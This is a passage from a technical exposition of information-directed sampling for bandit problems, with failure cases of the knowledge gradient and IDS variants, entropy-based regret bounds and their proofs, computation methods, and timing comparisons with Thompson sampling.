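The knowledge gradient can also fail in the earlier problem with one known and one unknown arm. Let p be the probability that arm 2 is the better one. If p is 1/4 or less, a single win raises it to at most 1/2, which leaves the posterior mean of arm 2 no higher than that of arm 1. Since no single result can make arm 2 the better choice, the rule gives no value to trying it, and the agent plays arm 1 forever. At p = 1/4, two wins in a row would have raised the posterior mean of arm 2 to 0.625. For the same p, the expected regret over a million rounds is 62,500, even though the number of rounds is known from the start.

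A modified version, KG*, handles this case by considering the value of sampling the same action many times. It does not help with the outside option, because outcomes there have no noise and repeating a test yields nothing new. The agent would instead need to value a sequence of different tests.

IDS avoids these failures because each halving reduces the entropy of A* by 0.69 nats, whether or not it changes the next decision. But IDS also looks only one step ahead, and it counts information only if it immediately changes each action's probability of being best. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives examples where this is not enough for a pure-exploration version of IDS, which ignores regret and always takes the action with the highest information gain.

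In one example, the agent knows that arm 1 shows which of the other arms is a guide, and that the guide's outcome identifies the best arm. Two pulls are therefore enough. But with ten arms, pulling arm 1 yields only 0.12 nats about the best arm, because it directly rules out only the guide as the best arm. Pulling any other untried arm yields at least 0.23 nats, because that arm might be the guide. The agent therefore neglects arm 1 and tries the other arms, finding the guide only by chance. The paper proves that, with seven or more arms and a strict enough confidence requirement, this agent needs more pulls on average than the best strategy. With ten arms, it needs an average of at least 2.67 pulls, compared with 2.

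In a more extreme example, arm 1 always has a mean reward of 0 until the agent has pulled it twice, after which its outcomes identify the best arm. The first pull has no information gain, so the agent never makes it. An agent using ordinary IDS would not make it either, since arm 1 also has the highest expected regret. Arm 1 changes with use, so this is not a standard bandit, but the same difficulty arises whenever an action is valuable only for what it makes possible later.

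### Irrelevant information

An agent can also value information too much. Russo and Van Roy consider an agent that maximises expected reward plus λ times the information gained about θ, where θ stands for everything unknown about the environment, not only the best action. In their example, a shop can show a customer any selection of its n products, but does not know how the customer ranks them. The customer picks the product they like best from those shown, and the shop's reward is the value they place on it, which is 1 for their favourite of all n products, 1/2 for their second favourite, 1/3 for their third, and so on.

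If the shop shows everything, the customer picks their favourite and the reward is 1 whatever the order, so the agent does not need to know it. The best action is certain from the start, which means the entropy of A* is zero. Under IDS, the agent shows everything in every round and has no regret.

The agent that values information about θ also shows everything in the first round and learns which product is the favourite. It would learn nothing more by showing everything again. If it hides the favourite, its reward falls to 1/2, but it learns which product comes second. With 100 products, it gains ln 99, or about 4.6, nats of information. If the weight on information is λ = 0.25, hiding the favourite scores 0.5 + 0.25 × 4.6, or 1.65, compared with 1 for showing everything.

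In the next round, the agent can hide the top two products to learn the third. If it continues this way, it experiments until round 50, when the expected reward and the weighted information add up to just over 1. By then it has given up about 45 units of reward to learn an order that never affects what it should do.

Putting information about θ into a ratio instead of a sum solves the problem in this example, because showing everything has zero regret and no experiment can improve on that, but it does not solve the problem in general. For example, we can add a third arm to the earlier known and unknown arms, with p = 1/4. The third arm always gives a reward of 0 but displays the next digit of a long random number unrelated to the other arms. Each digit gives ln 10, or about 2.3, nats of information about θ, while a play of arm 2 gives only 0.099.

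An agent that minimises squared regret per nat of information about θ does so by mixing arm 1 with the third arm, playing the third arm in one round out of eight. It never tries arm 2 until it has learned all the digits, which takes about 8,000 rounds if the number has 1,000 digits. IDS gives the third arm an information gain of zero, because its digits do not change the probability that arm 2 is best, and continues to play arm 2 in half of all rounds at p = 1/4.

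Information about the best action cannot exceed information about θ, because θ determines which action is best. Russo and Van Roy still consider the version based on θ useful because its information gain is sometimes much easier to compute. It works reasonably well when most of what the agent could learn is also relevant to its decision.

The two measures can favour different actions even when nothing in the problem looks irrelevant. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* considers an agent that can either set a variable X, which affects the reward, or leave it alone and observe. Suppose X is whether a patient receives a treatment, and doctors normally treat 95% of patients. Observing normal practice shows both how often doctors treat and how patients do in each case, so it may be the best way to learn about the whole system. But only one patient in twenty goes untreated, so an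 agent that already knows a lot about treated patients can learn more about which choice is better by withholding the treatment.

Lu and colleagues argue that an agent in a complex environment has to be selective about what it learns. An agent that may face any one of K known arcade games needs at most ln K nats to identify the game. A robot that might have to work in any physical setting would need a practically unlimited amount of information to identify its environment. The designer therefore has to choose a learning target, and the choice becomes harder when actions have lasting effects.

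### When the difference disappears

In a bandit with independent arms, playing one arm yields no information about the others. Playing an arm that cannot be the best therefore reveals nothing about which arm is, so its information gain is zero. Such an arm also has more expected regret than the greedy choice, so IDS never plays it, just as Thompson sampling and UCB never do.

If the agent sets a single variable with K possible values, and the effect of each value is unrelated to the effects of the others, the causal problem is exactly a standard bandit with K arms. In other causal problems, different actions share some unknown mechanisms, so IDS can also choose an action for what it reveals about the effects of other actions.

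Russo and colleagues accept that Thompson sampling can be far from optimal when a revealing action is available. They recommend it for problems where testing the most promising actions is also the best way to learn which one is optimal. With independent arms, an agent has no other way to learn. Thompson sampling and IDS still divide their trials differently in such problems, as with ad 3 in the earlier example. IDS had lower regret in Russo and Van Roy's simulations of them.

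Sometimes the agent observes the same things whatever it does. For example, a small investor who buys one stock a day also sees the price changes of all the others. Every action then has the same information gain, so the information ratio is lowest for the action with the least expected regret, and IDS becomes greedy. A Thompson sampling agent still buys each stock with the probability that it is the best one, so it gives up expected reward without learning anything extra.

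## What regret does the theory guarantee?

Over T rounds, the Bayesian regret of any rule is at most

√(Ψ̄ · H(A*) · T),

where Ψ̄ is the rule's average information ratio over those rounds and H(A*) is the entropy of the optimal action before any data. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved the bound for Thompson sampling, and the same proof covers IDS.

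### Proof of the central bound

The proof starts from a limit on how much the agent can learn. The expected information gains over T rounds add up to the entropy of A* at the start, H(A*), minus the entropy expected to remain at the end. Entropy is never negative, so the total cannot exceed H(A*). If ten arms are equally likely to be the best, the agent can expect to gain at most ln 10, or 2.30, nats, however long it runs. A single outcome can raise the entropy, as a click on ad 3 did in the earlier example, but the limit applies to the expected total.

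By the definition of the information ratio, the expected regret in round t is √(Ψₜgₜ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of these terms:

Σ √(Ψₜgₜ) ≤ √(Σ Ψₜ) · √(Σ gₜ).

The first factor on the right is √(Ψ̄T), and the second is at most √H(A*). Ψₜ and gₜ depend on what the agent observes, but the inequality also holds when we replace each sum with its expected value, which completes the proof.

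The regret bound is met exactly when the ratio and the information gain are the same in every round, so the worst case is an agent that learns slowly and steadily. Suppose the ratio is 5 and the information budget is 2.30 nats. An agent that spreads its learning evenly over 1,000 rounds gains 0.0023 nats per round. Its regret per round is √(5 × 0.0023), or 0.107, for a total of 107. If it learned everything in the first 100 rounds, its total regret would be at most 34, because it would gain no information after that and a finite ratio would then require zero regret.

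Because the bound grows like √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the problem with one known and one unknown arm, the information ratio under IDS never exceeds 0.455. If the unknown arm has a 1/4 probability of being better, H(A*) is 0.562 nats, and the regret over a million rounds is at most 506. An agent that always plays the known arm has a regret of 62,500.

A more informative prior also lowers the bound. Suppose one of the ten arms has a 90% chance of being the best and the other nine share the remaining 10% equally. H(A*) is then 0.54 nats instead of 2.30, and with a ratio of 5 the bound over 1,000 rounds falls from 107 to 52. Most earlier regret bounds depended only on which worlds were possible, not on how likely the agent thought each one was. The benefit assumes that the prior is right, because the bound applies to regret averaged over that prior.

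Uncertainty that does not affect the decision does not increase the regret bound. In the earlier example of a shop that can show all 100 of its products, H(A*) is zero, so the bound is zero too. If IDS instead counts information about the whole environment, the entropy term in the bound is the entropy over all possible rankings of the products, about 364 nats.

### From Thompson sampling to IDS

We need a limit on the information ratio to get a number from the central bound. IDS never has a higher ratio than Thompson sampling for the same posterior, so a limit that holds for Thompson sampling at every posterior also holds for IDS. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* uses this argument to bound the ratio in causal problems.

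With K actions whose rewards lie within a range of width 1, the ratio of Thompson sampling is at most K/2. To prove this, let α(a) be the probability that a is the best action, m(a) its posterior mean reward, and m(a|b) the mean it would have if the agent learned that b was the best. The expected reward of the optimal action is the sum of α(a)m(a|a), while Thompson sampling earns the sum of α(a)m(a) on average. Its expected regret is therefore

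Δ = Σ α(a)[m(a|a) − m(a)].

An action is informative if its outcomes depend on which action is the best. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about how far two distributions can differ, makes this precise:

g(a) ≥ 2 Σ α(b)[m(a|b) − m(a)]², summed over b.

Thompson sampling takes action a with probability α(a), so its information gain is the sum of α(a)g(a). Keeping only the terms where b is the same as a gives

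g ≥ 2 Σ α(a)²[m(a|a) − m(a)]².

The right-hand side is twice the sum of the squares of the K terms that sum to Δ. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the square of a sum of K terms is at most K times the sum of their squares. Therefore Δ² ≤ (K/2)g, so the ratio is at most K/2.

With one known and one unknown arm, the bound K/2 is 1, but Thompson sampling's information ratio at p = 1/4 is 0.354. The known arm contributes nothing to Δ, so only one of the two terms is above zero, which halves the bound. The rest of the difference comes from Pinsker's inequality and the dropped terms.

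A regret bound also holds for rewards without a fixed range if their noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The bound is then σ√(2KH(A*)T). Rewards within a range of width 1 correspond to σ = 1/2.

### How feedback changes the bound

The limit of K/2 holds even if no action gives information about the others. When actions do give information about one another, Russo and Van Roy prove smaller limits. In the table, H stands for H(A*). The last column gives the growth in regret, apart from a constant factor, that no algorithm can beat for every prior.

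| What the agent observes | Limit on the ratio | Regret bound | Best possible growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reward of the chosen action | K/2 | √(KHT/2) | √(KT) |
| Full feedback | 1/2 | √(HT/2) | √(T ln K) |
| Linear bandit with d features | d/2 | √(dHT/2) | √(dT ln K) |
| Semi-bandit feedback, m of d items | d/(2m²) | √(dHT/2)/m | √(dT/m) |

Under full feedback, the agent learns the same thing whatever it does, like the investor in the earlier example who sees every stock price. Since every action has the same information gain, the proof doesn't have to split the gain among K actions. The factor of K therefore drops out of the regret bound, and the number of actions matters only through the entropy, which is at most ln K. For ten arms that are equally likely to be best and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 34 instead of 107.

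For a linear bandit, the proof puts suitably weighted differences m(a|b) − m(a) in a K × K matrix. The diagonal entries add up to the regret, and the squares of all the entries add up to at most half the information gain. The square of the diagonal sum is at most the rank of the matrix times the sum of the squares. The rank is at most d because d unknown weights determine all the mean rewards, so the ratio of squared regret to information gain is at most d/2. With 1,000 actions, five features and 10,000 rounds, the limit on the ratio falls from 500 to 2.5, and the regret bound falls from 5,877 to 416.

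With semi-bandit feedback, an action is a set of items and the agent sees the result for each item in the set. For example, a manager might choose five of 20 projects to fund, which can be done in 15,504 ways, and see how each one performs, with the average performance as the reward. If the agent saw only the average, this would be a linear bandit with 20 features and a limit of 10. Seeing each funded project's performance lowers the limit to 20/50, or 0.4. The 0.4 limit requires the projects' outcomes to be independent given the agent's past observations.

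The regret bounds for full feedback and linear bandits match the best possible worst-case growth, up to constant factors. The semi-bandit bound can exceed that rate by a factor of about √ln(d/m). When feedback covers only the chosen arm and all K arms are equally likely to be best, the bound exceeds it by a factor of about √ln K.

Regret bounds that grow at the same rate can have very different constants. Russo and Van Roy cite a proof by Bubeck and Liu that the regret of Thompson sampling is at most 14√(KT), with no logarithm, and that for some priors no algorithm can get below √(KT)/20. With ten arms and 1,000 rounds, the upper bound is 1,400 and the lower bound is 5. The upper bound is useless here, because regret cannot exceed 1,000 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The entropy bound of 107 is much better, but still more than 20 times the lower bound. *Mirror Descent and the Information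 Ratio* proves a bound of √(2KT) for a different algorithm, even when an adversary picks the rewards. That bound is 141 here, and it is lower than the entropy bound with a uniform prior only when there are at least 55 arms.

### Why the bounds cannot rank the two rules

The bound of 107 for ten equally likely arms applies to both Thompson sampling and IDS. It rules out very poor performance. For example, an agent that picks arms at random has an expected regret of about 409 if click rates are uniform between 0 and 1. But the bound doesn't explain why IDS had lower regret than Thompson sampling in Russo and Van Roy's simulations. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) also describes the two rules as having the same worst-case bound, although IDS can do much better in some problems.

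IDS has a smaller ratio than Thompson sampling when both start from the same posterior, but this does not prove that its total regret is lower. After the first round, the two agents have often taken different actions and seen different outcomes, so their posteriors differ. The smallest ratio available to the IDS agent may then be larger than the Thompson sampling agent's ratio.

A lower information ratio can also go with higher regret. With one known and one unknown arm at p = 1/4, the expected regret in the first round is 0.125 under IDS and 0.094 under Thompson sampling. If there is only one round, the information gained has no use, so Thompson sampling does better. Yet the central bound is lower for IDS (0.42) than for Thompson sampling (0.45).

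Minimising the ratio in each round also differs from minimising its average over all rounds. Sometimes the agent would do better to accept a high ratio now to reach a posterior from which it can learn with little regret, as in the earlier problem where one arm shows which other arm is a guide. Russo and Van Roy therefore describe the one-round problem as a proxy for the many-round problem. Hirling and colleagues give the same reason for minimising the ratio when later rewards count for less. The policy affects their bound only through the ratio, so keeping the ratio low keeps the bound low.

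In some problems, we can get a much more informative bound by calculating the ratios themselves instead of relying on a general limit. In the earlier search for one special component among 1,024, the linear limit on the ratio is 512 for both rules, so the regret bound exceeds the number of rounds until about round 3,550. The actual first-round ratios are 129 for Thompson sampling and 1.4 for IDS. The IDS ratio stays at or below 1.44 while the agent halves the candidates, and the entropy is 6.93 nats. Over the ten rounds the agent needs, the bound is √(1.44 × 6.93 × 10), or about 10, and the actual expected regret is about 9.

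### Ratios with other exponents

When the best possible regret grows faster than √T, as in some of the partial monitoring problems mentioned earlier, a ratio with a higher exponent can give a better bound. Let Ψₖ be a limit on Δᵏ/g that holds in every round. The expected regret in a round is then at most (Ψₖg)^(1/k). Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

Regret ≤ (Ψₖ H(A*))^(1/k) · T^(1 − 1/k).

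An exponent of 2 gives the central bound again, and an exponent of 3 gives one that grows like T^(2/3). *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* introduced these bounds and showed that ordinary IDS, which minimises the squared ratio, nearly achieves all of them for exponents of 2 or more, so the designer does not have to know which exponent suits the problem.

This works because IDS limits how much regret the agent accepts in any round. If π is the distribution that IDS chooses and π′ is any other, a small move from π towards π′ cannot lower the squared ratio. Setting the derivative in that direction to be at least zero gives

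2Δ(π′) ≥ Δ(π)[1 + g(π′)/g(π)] ≥ Δ(π).

The expected regret of IDS in a round is therefore at most twice that of the greedy action, so the doubling found earlier with a known arm is the worst case. By the same inequality, IDS keeps Δᵏ/g within a factor of 2^(k − 2) of its minimum. For k = 3, this raises the regret bound by 26%.

*Information Directed Sampling for Sparse Linear Bandits* applies the result to problems with d features, of which at most s affect the reward. The squared ratio's limit grows with d, as in any linear bandit. For the cubed ratio, the paper proves a limit of s²/(4C), where C measures how well the available actions can test all the features. This limit does not grow with d, but it holds only if the optimal action involves at most s features.

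To prove the cubed limit, the paper considers an agent that mostly uses Thompson sampling but explores with a small probability γ. Exploring adds regret in proportion to γ, but it also provides data about all the features, so the other part of the bound scales as 1/√γ. Choosing γ to balance the two gives a limit on Δ³/g. The mixed rule is needed only for the proof, because the cubed ratio of IDS is at most twice that of the mixed rule.

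If B is a limit on the information the agent can gain about A*, the regret of IDS is at most the smaller of

√(dBT/2) and (s²BT²/(2C))^(1/3).

The second bound is better when data are scarce. If C is 1 and we ignore constants, the two bounds are equal after about d³B/s⁴ rounds. With 1,000 features, five of which matter, and 10,000 actions, that is about 15 million rounds. A simpler method that explores first and then commits to one action also has regret that grows like T^(2/3), but it does worse than necessary once data are plentiful. The regret of IDS grows at close to the best possible rate whether data are scarce or plentiful.

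The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is in how they depend on s, the number of relevant features. With little data and many actions, the regret bound for IDS grows in proportion to s, while the best known lower bound grows like s^(1/3). *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2025) narrows the gap by showing that a related cubed ratio grows at most like s, instead of s².

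### Very many actions

The entropy of A* can grow without limit as the number of actions increases, and it can be infinite when actions vary continuously. But a company setting a price loses little by choosing 10.01 when the best price is 10.00. Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, therefore count only the information needed to find a nearly optimal action.

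They group the possible worlds so that, within a group, the best action for one world loses at most ε in any other. Instead of the full entropy, the bound then uses the information needed to identify the right group, plus a charge of ε per round:

Regret ≤ √(Γ · ln N · T) + εT,

where N is the number of groups and Γ is a limit on the information ratio for learning the group. Smaller groups reduce the charge but increase N. For a linear bandit whose features and weights lie in a ball of radius 1, with rewards scaled to a range of width 1, Γ is at most d/2 and N is at most (1/ε + 1)ᵈ. With five features, 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.01, the first term is 760 and the second is 100. The total is 860 however many actions there are. The entropy bound with equally likely actions would exceed this only with more than about seven trillion actions, so for a moderate number of actions it is still the better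 one.

In general, this method gives regret of order d√(T ln T) for linear bandits, while the lower bound is of order d√T. Dong and Van Roy's proof assumes finitely many possible worlds and actions. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to continuous sets of both. When nearby actions have similar rewards, the paper's bound replaces N with the number of points needed to have one within a chosen distance of every action.

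*Chained Information-Theoretic bounds and Tight Regret Rate for Linear Bandit Problems* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2024) had already removed the remaining logarithm. The proof approximates the optimal action on a series of ever finer grids and bounds the regret added by each refinement. Since neighbouring grid points have similar rewards, later refinements add little, and the total bound is of order d√T. The proof requires rewards that vary smoothly between actions, and it applies to a variant of Thompson sampling that updates its posterior only every second round.

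These results do not automatically apply to IDS, because they compare Thompson sampling with a simplified version of itself that learns only the group or grid point, whereas IDS minimises a ratio based on A*. *Information Directed Sampling for Sparse Linear Bandits* bounds the regret of IDS using the fact that the agent's data cannot contain more information about A* than about the unknown weights. With noisy rewards, the information about the weights grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the regret of IDS in a linear bandit is of order d√T, up to a logarithmic factor, even with infinitely many actions.

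In a logistic bandit, each reward is a click or no click, and the chance of a click is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of features, with steepness β. Older regret bounds grew without limit as β increased, even though a steep curve makes outcomes almost certain and should make learning easier. Dong and Van Roy avoided this problem only by assuming a limit on the information ratio that they had checked by computer but not proved. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) proved a limit on the ratio that does not depend on β. The resulting regret bound for Thompson sampling grows only logarithmically with β and does not depend on the number of actions.

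### When the best action changes

If the best action can change over time, the agent must keep learning. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) replaces the entropy of A* with the entropy of the whole sequence of best actions. The bound on regret per round then depends on the entropy rate, the average uncertainty that each round adds to the sequence.

Suppose the best of ten arms changes once every 10,000 rounds on average, and each of the other nine is equally likely to replace it. The entropy rate is about 0.0012 nats per round, so with an information ratio of at most 5, the long-run regret of Thompson sampling is at most √(5 × 0.0012), or about 0.08, per round. If the best arm changes once every 100 rounds, the bound rises to 0.62. Picking arms at random loses only 0.41 per round when click rates are uniformly distributed, so the bound is no longer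 useful.

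## How are regret and information gain computed, and at what cost?

In every round, an agent using IDS must compute the expected regret Δ(a) and the information gain g(a) of each action. Both are averages over the posterior. Thompson sampling needs only a single draw from the posterior, so most of the extra computation in IDS goes into these averages. Russo and Van Roy know of no efficient procedure that works for every problem, because with many unknown quantities the averages become integrals over many dimensions. They give methods for several common cases.

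### A finite set of worlds

Suppose there are finitely many possible worlds, and the agent knows the posterior probability of each world and the probability of every outcome in it. The agent first finds the best action in each world. It then computes α(b), the probability that action b is the best, by adding up the posterior probabilities of the worlds where b is the best.

For each action a, the agent then fills in a table of joint probabilities, with a row for each possible best action b and a column for each outcome y. To get an entry, it takes the worlds where b is the best, multiplies the probability of each by the probability of y in that world, and adds up the results. For the earlier problem with one known and one unknown arm, at p = 1/4, the table for playing arm 2 is:

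| | Win | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 is the best | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| Arm 2 is the best | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

If the outcome had no bearing on which arm is the best, each entry would equal its row total times its column total. The information gain measures how far the table is from that:

g(a) = Σ P(b, y) ln [P(b, y) / (α(b)P(y))].

The four terms add up to 0.099 nats, the same figure as the entropy calculation gave earlier.

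To compute each arm's regret, the agent averages the best action's mean reward over the same worlds, which gives 0.5625 here, and subtracts the arm's posterior mean.

With L worlds, K actions and N outcomes, filling in the tables takes about L × K × N multiplications. This is fast for a thousand worlds, but there would be 10²⁰ worlds if each of ten ads could have any of 100 click rates.

### Click rates on a grid

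When the arms are independent, the agent can work with one arm's posterior at a time instead of listing worlds. Let f_a(x) be the posterior density of arm a's click rate, and F_a(x) the probability that this rate is below x. Arm a is the best if its rate is x and every other rate is lower, so

α(a) = ∫ f_a(x) Π F_b(x) dx,

where the product covers all the other arms b. Similar integrals give m(a|b), the mean click rate of arm a if the agent learned that b was the best. The expected regret is then Σ α(b)m(b|b) − m(a), where m(a) is the posterior mean.

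A click-or-no-click outcome depends only on its mean, so these averages are also enough for the information gain:

g(a) = Σ α(b) D(m(a|b) ‖ m(a)), summed over b.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. For click probabilities r and s, it is r ln(r/s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − s)).

In the three-ad example, ad 3 has a posterior mean of 0.40. If the agent learned that ad 3 was best, the mean would rise to 0.71, and if it learned that ad 1 was best, the mean would fall to 0.33. The two divergences are 0.195 and 0.0097. Weighting them by the probabilities 0.18 and 0.82 gives an information gain of 0.043 nats.

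A computer approximates each integral by a sum over n points between 0 and 1. The slowest step is computing m(a|b) for every pair of the K arms, which takes time proportional to K²n. With 1,000 points, that means about 100,000 terms for ten arms and 4.9 million for 70. Storing the densities can save some work, since only the arm just played has a new posterior.

### Estimating both quantities from samples

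If the integrals are too hard, the agent can draw worlds from the posterior and treat them as the only possible ones. The procedure is:

1. Draw M worlds from the posterior.
2. Find the best action in each, and group the worlds by best action.
3. Estimate α(b) as the share of worlds in group b.
4. Average each action's mean reward over all the worlds to get m(a), and over group b to get m(a|b).
5. Estimate the expected regret as Σ α(b)m(b|b) − m(a).
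6. Average each action's outcome probabilities in the same two ways, and estimate g(a) as the average divergence between the group's distribution and the overall one, weighted by α(b).

Suppose an agent with two ads, A and B, draws four worlds:

| World | Click rate of A | Click rate of B | Best ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | B |

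The overall means are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The best ad's click rate averages (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9)/4 = 0.7, so the expected regrets are 0.1 and 0.3. In the three worlds where A is the best, B has a mean of 0.233, and in the remaining world it has a rate of 0.9. The divergences of these from 0.4 are 0.062 and 0.551, so

g(B) = 0.75 × 0.062 + 0.25 × 0.551 = 0.184 nats.

The same steps give g(A) = 0.007. With these numbers, the earlier formula for mixing two actions gives a probability of 0.42 that the agent shows B. Thompson sampling would show B with probability 0.25.

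Four draws are far too few in practice. Ad A seems slightly informative only because its rate happens to be low in world 4, and one draw isn't enough to tell whether A tends to be worse when B is the best. With too few draws, an action that could be the best may also never come up as the best. If an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the best, there is about a 90% chance that it won't be the best in any of 10,000 draws. If the same action is best in every draw, every estimated gain is zero and the agent has no reason to explore.

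The method only needs a way to draw samples from the posterior, not a formula for it. Russo and Van Roy therefore suggest combining the method with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that can sample from distributions too complex to compute or store.

### Variance-based IDS

Estimating g(a) requires the whole distribution of outcomes, which can be awkward when rewards are continuous. Variance-based IDS needs only the means. It replaces g(a) with

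v(a) = Σ α(b)[m(a|b) − m(a)]², summed over b,

which is the variance of the action's expected reward as the identity of the best action varies. If learning which action is the best would greatly change the agent's estimate of a's reward, then observing that reward must say something about which action is the best.

For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives a lower bound on the information gain. The information gain is the average divergence between the outcome distribution when b is the best and the overall distribution. Looking only at the reward and discarding the rest of the outcome cannot increase a divergence. Pinsker's inequality then says that the divergence is at least 2δ², where δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The means of two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 cannot differ by more than δ. Each divergence is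 therefore at least 2[m(a|b) − m(a)]², and averaging over b gives

g(a) ≥ 2v(a).

For ad 3, v is 0.021, so the lower bound is 0.042 nats, just below the actual gain of 0.043. In the four-world example, v is 0.0033 for A and 0.083 for B, and the agent again shows B with probability 0.42.

Variance-based IDS keeps the earlier upper limits on the information ratio, K/2 in general and d/2 for linear bandits with d features. The limits still hold because variance-based IDS minimises the ratio with a variance-based lower bound in place of the information gain g, and the proofs for Thompson sampling used only that bound on g.

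However, the variance can be a poor substitute for information gain when an action's reward varies little but still identifies the best action. In the earlier example with eight ordinary actions, action 0 reveals the winner, but its v is 0.019, compared with 0.109 for an ordinary action. Squared regret divided by v is 36.5 for action 0 and 7.0 for an ordinary action, so a variance-based agent would start by guessing, as Thompson sampling does. Russo and Van Roy recommend the variance only for some problems where the agent observes its own reward.

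Linear bandits are the case where it saves the most work. If φ_a is the vector of action a's features, μ the posterior mean of the weights and μ_b their mean when b is the best action, then

v(a) = φ_aᵀ L φ_a, with L = Σ α(b)(μ_b − μ)(μ_b − μ)ᵀ.

The agent estimates μ, μ_b and α(b) from the grouped draws and computes the d × d matrix L once per round. After that, each action needs only a short multiplication. *Information Directed Sampling for Sparse Linear Bandits* uses the same calculation for problems where few features matter.

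An agent that measures information gain about all the weights, instead of about the best action, can compute it without sampling. With a normal posterior of covariance Σ and noise variance σ², the gain is ½ ln(1 + φ_aᵀΣφ_a/σ²). This measure also rewards the agent for learning about weights that do not affect the choice of action. Kirschner and colleagues use a formula of this kind in partial monitoring.

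### Choosing the mixture

Once the agent has Δ and g, it can find the best mixture by checking every pair of actions, since a mixture of two is always enough. K actions form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the time grows like K². Kirschner and colleagues prove that if the agent checks only the pairs that include the action with the lowest estimated regret, the best ratio it finds is at most 4/3 of the minimum. With this restriction, the time grows like K, and the regret bound rises by at most about 15%.

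If the agent is certain of the best action, that action's regret and information gain are both zero, so its ratio is 0/0. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) sets this ratio to zero, so the agent takes the action.

Checking pairs becomes harder if the agent sees a context, such as a visitor's profile, before each choice. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* minimises a separate ratio for each context, so the pair search still works. Kirschner and colleagues also consider minimising one ratio averaged over all contexts, so the agent can explore in the contexts where exploring adds the least regret. They solve this with a general method for convex problems and suggest t² iterations in round t, which would be a million in round 1,000.

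IDS remains difficult to compute for very large sets of actions. The road network with 184,756 routes has about 17 billion pairs of routes, and even the shorter search needs Δ and g for every route. Thompson sampling only has to draw one set of travel times and run a standard shortest-path program. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) shows that, with a looser estimate of regret, the computation for IDS can be proportional to the number of actions, as it is for UCB, but it leaves open how to avoid going through every action.

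### Measured computing times

Russo and Van Roy timed their programs for IDS and Thompson sampling on three kinds of bandit. On the kind with click-or-no-click rewards, IDS took 0.011 seconds per decision with ten arms, about 440 times as long as Thompson sampling's 0.000025 seconds. With 70 arms, IDS took 0.186 seconds, about 6,600 times as long as Thompson sampling's 0.000028 seconds.

| Problem | IDS (seconds) | Variance-based IDS (seconds) | Thompson sampling (seconds) |
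|---|---|---|---|
| 10 click-or-no-click arms | 0.0110 | 0.0106 | 0.000025 |
| 70 click-or-no-click arms | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.000028 |
| 10 arms with normal rewards | – | 0.0030 | 0.000008 |
| 70 arms with normal rewards | – | 0.039 | 0.000006 |
| Linear, 15 arms, 3 features | – | 0.0043 | 0.00018 |
| Linear, 100 arms, 30 features | – | 0.080 | 0.00012 |

The variance-based version is hardly faster for click-or-no-click rewards because it needs the same conditional means m(a|b), and computing those takes most of the time. With normal rewards, a formula for the mean of a truncated normal distribution simplifies that step. The times for the linear problem are for 10,000 draws per decision.

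Whether these times matter depends on the application. A website with a million visitors a day has an average of 0.086 seconds to serve each one. One processor running this program could keep up with ten ads but not 70. A laboratory that runs one experiment a week would not notice the difference. Russo and Van Roy expect that parallel processing or better-optimised code could speed IDS up considerably.

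### Doing the work in advance

Thompson sampling is fast in these tests because finding the best of 70 arms in a drawn world is easy. If an action is a continuous setting and the only model is a slow simulator, every draw requires a separate search for the best setting. Kobiela and Gutmann (2026), in *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design*, move this work to a training stage before the first experiment. Amortising here means doing the work once and reusing the result.

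They first train a neural network on the simulator to turn any values of the unknown parameters into a nearly optimal design. They then simulate many series of experiments, choosing about half the designs at random and half by Thompson sampling. For each round, they fit two more networks to these histories. One approximates the posterior over the parameters, and the other approximates the distribution over the best design. Both are normalising flows, which are networks that make it quick to draw samples and compute probability densities.

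To estimate a design's information gain, the program computes the entropy of the current distribution over the best design, simulates possible outcomes, and uses the next round's network to get the entropy after each one. The information gain is the average fall in entropy. The program estimates expected regret from draws of the parameters. This version of IDS picks the single design with the lowest ratio of regret to information gain, rather than a mixture of designs. The program can compare a set of Thompson draws or search the whole range of designs, including those that could not be optimal. Thompson draws are available as soon as the data arrive, while scoring and searching add some delay.

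The first test problem is to make *E. coli* produce as much green fluorescent protein as possible. The agent sets how strongly to activate the added gene, but too much activation overloads the cell. The simulator consists of 22 coupled differential equations with three unknown parameters. In each of 1,000 simulated runs, the agent used one rule to choose three experiments, then chose the design with the highest expected output for the fourth. The table gives the mean regret of that final design and the total regret of the first three.

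| Rule for the first three experiments | Final, Thompson draws only | First three, Thompson draws only | Final, whole range | First three, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected regret (greedy) | 0.105 | 0.955 | 0.111 | 0.969 |
| One-step lookahead | 0.014 | 3.098 | 0.007 | 6.086 |
| Information gain only | 0.013 | 3.122 | 0.009 | 6.622 |
| IDS | 0.012 | 0.879 | 0.013 | 0.890 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.027 | 1.313 | – | – |

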